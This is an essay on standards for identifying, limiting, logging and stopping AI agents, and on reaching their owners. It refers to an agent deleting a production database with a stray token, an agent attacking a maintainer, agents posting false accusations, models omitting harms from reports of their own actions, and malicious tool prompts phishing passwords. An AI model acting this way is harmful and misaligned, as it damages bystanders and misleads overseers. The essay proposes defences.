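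In January the centre had already asked the public how to secure agents, and Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised the answers. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and other respondents wanted at least one control outside the model that works the same way every time. One filing cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time, so owners shouldn't rely on the model to refuse. A large group wanted each agent to have its own credentials and narrow authority, both revocable at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, which deal mainly with people logging in, are a foundation but don't fully cover agents.

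NIST's cybersecurity centre began a separate project on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes building working examples from commercial products and publishing a guide to them. The project would start from existing standards. OAuth and OpenID Connect would handle permission and login, as they do on the web. SPIFFE would give each running program its own cryptographic identity, and SCIM would create and delete agents' accounts across several systems.

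The paper also lists many questions, including most of those a stranger would want answered. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can keep a tamper-proof log of its actions and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation. They also ask how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, whether its identity should outlast a single task, and how to limit its access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that more than 600 formal responses came in.

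In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* reported that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. They also give agents keys that last for months, leave those keys in configuration files and logs, and grant agents far more access than the job needs. An agent that tries many ways to reach its goal may use credentials that somebody forgot to delete.

All of these problems have at least partial remedies. A token can expire within minutes and work at only one service. An extension of OAuth called DPoP ties a token to its holder's private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. With another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, an agent can ask for permission to pay one hotel $280 instead of permission to make payments in general. If the token that PocketOS's coding agent came across had covered only the test environment, or had expired the previous week, the agent could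 not have used it to delete the company's production database.

NIST is more cautious about human approval. It compares owners who tire of approval requests to victims of an attack in which the attacker keeps sending login requests until the target accepts one. One alternative is a "flight plan", in which the owner approves a set of actions in advance. This seems better suited to a refund request than to an agent that looks for its own projects, because an owner can approve a plan only if its steps are reasonably clear.

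On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series with principles for building such systems. The project was still at an early stage in mid-November. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but a draft project description was not yet available. (NIST now often writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".) The government also lacks a unified system across agencies for identifying its own agents, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

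### Protocols for talking to other people's software

NIST's guidance is mostly about how organisations should use protocols that others write. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. It uses OAuth for permissions, but its 2025 versions make them optional for developers. A tool that uses them must reject any token meant for another service and must not pass on any token it receives. These rules forbid a chain of companies from passing along an assistant's token, a shortcut that would remove the limits on each step.

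MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets software ask the user a question in the middle of a task. It is useful for checking, for example, whether the user would accept a later flight, but malicious software could use it to ask for a password. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way, as NIST points out, but the warning protects only users whose software follows it.

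Google published *Agent2Agent* in 2025 so that agents from different makers could give each other work. Each agent presents an "agent card", a file listing its name, skills, web address and accepted ways of logging in. Its operator can sign the card, which lets others detect any later change. In the 2025 version, the card also has an optional entry for the name of the organisation behind the agent. Even if the card were complete, the tour guide could find it only if he knew which agent had written the emails.

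For ordinary websites, the most useful standard is RFC 9421, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024 for signing web requests. The sender selects some parts of a request, such as the site's name and the time, puts them in a fixed order and signs the resulting text. The site rebuilds that text from the request it received and checks that the signature matches. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way, under a scheme called Web Bot Auth.

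A basic Web Bot Auth signature has to cover little more than the site's name and an expiry time. If an agent posts a false accusation, such a signature shows that the agent visited the site but not that it wrote the accusation. RFC 9421 also allows the sender to sign a hash of the post, which ties the signature to the text. Platforms that want evidence of what an agent posted, and not only a way to recognise visitors, should require agents to sign this hash.

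The IETF has not settled what an agent's identity should refer to. In November its working groups on OAuth and on the identity of running software met jointly in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that they discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it, which OAuth has often blurred. Thousands of owners may run copies of the same agent, and a copy may create helpers of its own. A shop that blocks the software turns away all those owners, while blocking one copy may only lead its owner to start another.

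Work on tracing delegation from one agent to the next is at an even earlier stage. The same meeting held a session on this called AUDIT, in a format the IETF generally uses to find out whether there is enough interest to set up a working group. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, also has a community group on identity for AI. In March, the group answered NIST's questions about securing agents in the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The Technology Policy Institute lists the foundation among those that want every agent to have its own credentials.

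The table matches this work, and some older internet standards, to what someone like the tour guide would need.

| Need | What exists | What a stranger still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Signed web requests, OpenID Connect | A link to the owner, since most signatures identify only the agent's maker |
| Limited authority | OAuth with Rich Authorization Requests | An agreed way to forbid an agent to publish claims about people |
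| Delegation across organisations | Token exchange, early work on tracing | A record of the whole chain that every company in it accepts |
| Tamper-evident records on both sides | Techniques for linking log entries, signed requests | Matching records at the owner and the platform, and a duty to keep them |
| Revocation | Ways to cancel a token or delete an account | Any means of stopping an agent without its owner, its maker or a platform |
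| Contact for complaints | Contact files and "abuse" mailboxes for websites | An address that goes with the agent |
| Notice to those harmed | Voluntary practices for AI developers | A duty on owners to tell the person affected |

### Agents from outside

Much of this work seems to assume that one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The assumption is explicit in NIST's identity project. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to companies' internal uses, where it is easier to see and control what agents do. Their examples are agents that help with office work, analyse security data, or write and release software. They leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", so the project does not currently cover the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. A later stage could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals.

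NIST sensibly begins with companies' own agents. A company can give each of its agents an identity, keep all the logs and change the rules when something goes wrong, so its engineers can test whether an approach works. In the August post, NIST acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder. A shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials, linked to their user, but NIST calls that work early. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

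The criticism is less fair to the protocols. OAuth was designed to connect different companies' services, and a website can check a signed request from a visitor it has never dealt with. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats trust between organisations and delegation through networks of agents as separate problems, each with its own use case. SpruceID, which sells identity software, wants an agent's permissions to be signed documents that any other company's system can check.

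The protocols depend on everyone involved wanting them to work. The travel company has to want its agent to carry a credential, and the hotel has to run software that checks it. If either doesn't, the email still arrives. The guide takes no part in the exchange, so he learns nothing from it even when it works perfectly.

Longer chains of agents are difficult even for willing companies. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells customers whose systems depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer". On open networks, there may be no company to issue the first credential. In *Re*, a comment on NIST's concept paper, astral100 points out that such networks have no central identity provider and that an agent may need to keep its identity when it moves to another host. The comment proposes basing trust on agents' observed behavior and what others in the community say about them, but this brings back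 the problem of fake identities and false reports.

### Records that neither side can rewrite

Only the agent's owner held the records needed to answer Shambaugh's questions about the attack on him, and the owner could have changed them before showing them to anyone. For decades, engineers have known a fairly simple way to make such changes detectable.

Suppose the travel company's agent keeps a log. Entry 1 records an instruction to warn the hotels, entry 2 the text of the warning, and entry 3 the 40 addresses it went to. In each entry after the first, the agent's software includes a hash of the previous entry. If somebody later rewrites the instruction in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2.

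The company holds the whole log, so it could rewrite entry 1 and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the software can send the newest hash to an outside service every hour. The service cannot recover the text from the hash. If the company then changed anything more than an hour old, its log would not match the hash the service kept. The company can still leave something out when the log is written, or delete the entire log. If it deleted the log, the stored hashes would still show a court that one had existed, and the court could ask what happened to it.

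A second signature would link the owner's log to the platform's. When an agent posts a review, it would sign a request containing a hash of the text, and the platform would return a signed receipt with the same hash and the time. The owner then couldn't plausibly deny what the agent wrote, and the platform would find it hard to misstate when the review appeared.

In the matplotlib case, receipts from GitHub would have added little because its public record was already good. A log with hashes stored externally would have been much more useful, because it could have shown whether the owner typed an instruction in the seventh hour of the agent's 59-hour run, and when "Don't stand down" entered the persona file. The program around the model has to write this log, because models' reports of their own actions sometimes leave out the harm. Kotz reports that two coalitions asked NIST for much the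 same thing, including durable logs and a clear separation between what the human intended and what the agent did.

No widely accepted standard specifies how long an ordinary owner should keep these records. A month would be too short for defamation cases, since a victim in California has a year to sue and may need much of that time to find the owner. Keeping everything for two years would cover that period and leave some time for serving court papers, but it would also preserve a detailed account of the owner's life.

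In Flanagan's example, an agent's full log could reveal not only that someone visited several airlines' websites, but also that they told the agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. It is therefore better for the owner to keep the full log, encrypted, and for outsiders to hold only the hashes. A court could order the owner to produce the part about one post, and check it against those hashes without reading the rest.

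### Stopping an agent and reaching its owner

Existing standards handle revocation fairly well for the people who gave an agent its permission. An owner can cancel a token, and a company can use SCIM to remove an agent's accounts from several systems in one step. A platform can also refuse any request signed with a particular key. A person being libelled by an agent can't do any of these things, and needs a way to reach someone who can.

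Since 1997, an internet standard has reserved email addresses beginning with "abuse@" for complaints about a domain. In 2022, the IETF published a format called security.txt, a small file at a fixed place on a website that must contain an expiry date and a way to contact the owner. The file is meant for people who find security flaws, but the same idea would be easy to apply to AI agents. An agent's signature, its agent card or a line in its emails could point to a complaint address. A relay service could forward complaints to the owner, who would remain anonymous unless a court decided otherwise.

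An address is useless if nobody reads the messages or acts on them. The matplotlib agent told its owner about the bad reactions, and the owner answered with a vague remark about being more professional. A standard would therefore need a time limit and a second recipient. If the owner hasn't replied within a day, for example, the complaint could go to the company that hosts the agent, which can suspend it. Competitors would send false complaints, so it would be safer for the host to pause only public posts and messages to strangers while a person investigates, and let the agent continue private tasks such as sorting its owner's receipts.

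That kind of partial stop requires knowing which agent did what. In its framework for responding to incidents, Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, treats some incidents as inevitable and judges AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them. An organisation that can do neither may fail to see how far an incident has spread, and then shut down everything to be safe. An owner with twenty agents on one shared account may have no other option.

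*Notice* means telling people that an agent has harmed them. Official schemes mostly send this information elsewhere. In slides on NIST's website, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes incident reporting as flowing one way, typically from industry to an authority. The slides mention affected parties under incident response, the work of containing and repairing the damage. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary document by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, calls in its reporting section for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. Parnes objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed.

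The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does more for outsiders. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign it must give users, other developers and third parties clear channels for reporting serious incidents. They then have 2 to 15 days to report to the authorities, depending on severity, and must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem. But the code applies to providers of the most capable models, not to the owners of agents. It also mainly covers incidents such as deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, so a tour guide's loss of a season's work would probably not qualify.

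A better precedent for him is the law on data breaches. Every American state requires companies to tell people when certain kinds of their personal data have leaked, so that they can protect themselves. A similar rule could require an owner who learns that an agent has published a false claim about someone to tell that person and everyone who received the claim. It would have made the travel company write to the guide and all the hotels. It would not affect owners who never find out, unless it also covered those who had ignored a complaint.

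NIST may eventually take up such questions. More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. That work would also need to cover people outside these three groups.

### Standardising software that changes every few months

OpenClaw has rebuilt its scheduler since February, and Muse and Dots did not exist until the second half of the year. A detailed standard written now may lock in a way of building agents that developers would otherwise have dropped by next summer. Companies that helped write the standard would have a reason to defend it, since their products would already comply.

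Setting a standard too early is riskiest when it describes how an agent works inside. A complaint address or a signature on a public post will be just as useful if the model behind the agent changes, so there is little reason to delay standards for those. A common format for delegation chains is harder to settle, because engineers still disagree about what a chain should record and few have tried long ones in practice. It seems wiser to test several formats first. NIST is being reasonably flexible, since it now releases material in stages and reviews comments as they arrive instead of setting one deadline. But until there is a standard, owners will keep using whatever their software does by default, which at present often means sharing a password.

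Small developers worry instead that they won't be able to afford to comply. Several of the companies that asked NIST for stronger agent identities, including Okta and Cloudflare, sell products that provide or check them. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, proposed a naming system for agents based on web addresses. A rule that requires a paid certificate and an annual audit would suit these companies much better than a student with one OpenClaw agent, though that doesn't make their proposals wrong.

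Much of the work can be done once for everyone. Website encryption used to require a certificate that many small sites didn't want to pay for, until a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates free and automatically in 2015. OpenClaw's developers could similarly build signing and a tamper-evident log into the program, and every owner would get both with the next update. There is some evidence that a small team can build functions like these. GrokingClaw's *NIST NCCoE Public Comment* describes a free-standing tool of 8,600 lines of code that signs web requests, produces agent cards, narrows permissions along a chain and keeps linked logs. However, the comment is partly an advertisement, and short code is not necessarily secure.

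The cost of audits is harder to reduce, because someone has to do them. A sensible standard would require them only for companies that run thousands of agents and for agents that handle other people's money. A hobbyist whose agent fixes typing errors should only have to sign the agent's posts and answer complaints.

### Owners who ignore the standard

The owner of the matplotlib agent stayed anonymous, switched between model providers and told the agent not to ask questions. Such a person seems unlikely to read a NIST guideline. Malicious owners will not comply either, so a voluntary standard might burden careful owners without changing how others behave.

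The same thing happened on the web with Do Not Track, a signal that browsers let people send from about 2010 to ask websites not to follow them around the internet. Most sites ignored it and lost nothing by doing so. The group writing the standard closed in 2019 without finishing.

Authentication has worked better for email because large companies were prepared to refuse unauthenticated messages. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove which domain the messages come from, using standards that had existed for years. It can reject messages that don't comply. Google later reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65%. Plenty of spam still carries a valid signature, but the signature identifies a domain that the receiver can block.

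Platforms could do the same with agents by refusing those that don't identify themselves, but not overnight. Arkose Labs found a verified signature on only 2.3% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate this summer, so a shop that refused agents without one would turn away nearly every legitimate agent. It would make more sense to announce a date well in advance and begin with the compromise described earlier, under which agents need a credential to post or write to strangers but not to read. Makers would then have a commercial reason to sign, because their customers would complain when an agent couldn't post.

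Some agents will pretend to be people, and a site cannot refuse an agent it mistakes for a customer using Chrome. Requiring a credential from everyone who posts would catch more agents, but it would also make millions of people prove something about themselves because a few agents misbehave. Whether that is worthwhile probably depends on the site. A code repository whose maintainers already check contributors might accept it, but a support forum for people with an illness should not.

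Platforms may also refuse agents for commercial reasons. Flanagan observes that an agent that compares prices and buys exactly what its owner asked for, without seeing an advertisement, threatens some business models. Amazon has already tried to keep out Perplexity's shopping agent. If agents must identify themselves to enter, a shop could use that information to exclude its competitors' agents. It would help if platforms published their criteria for admitting agents, and if a rule stopped them from turning away a properly identified agent merely because of who made it. Competition authorities, not the platforms themselves, would have to enforce that rule.

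So far nobody has the job of checking compliance in general. The Future Society (2026), reporting on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on serious AI incidents, finds that accountability is fragmented between the companies involved and that enforcement mechanisms are largely absent. Much of the enforcement could come from parties that already have something to withhold. For example, governments can refuse to buy agents that don't meet a standard, and insurers can refuse to cover businesses that keep no logs. The payment card industry has worked this way for about twenty years. Shops that accept cards are required by contract to meet its security standard, and those that don't can be fined or lose the ability to take cards.

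An agent that publishes on its owner's blog takes no card payments and may have no insurer. The closest equivalent to a platform is the company that rents out the server, which usually has a paying customer it can contact. That company could require a complaint address for any agent that publishes from its machines, and suspend the site if nobody answers complaints. An owner could still move to a more lenient host abroad, or run the agent and the blog from a computer at home, where only the internet provider could refuse service.
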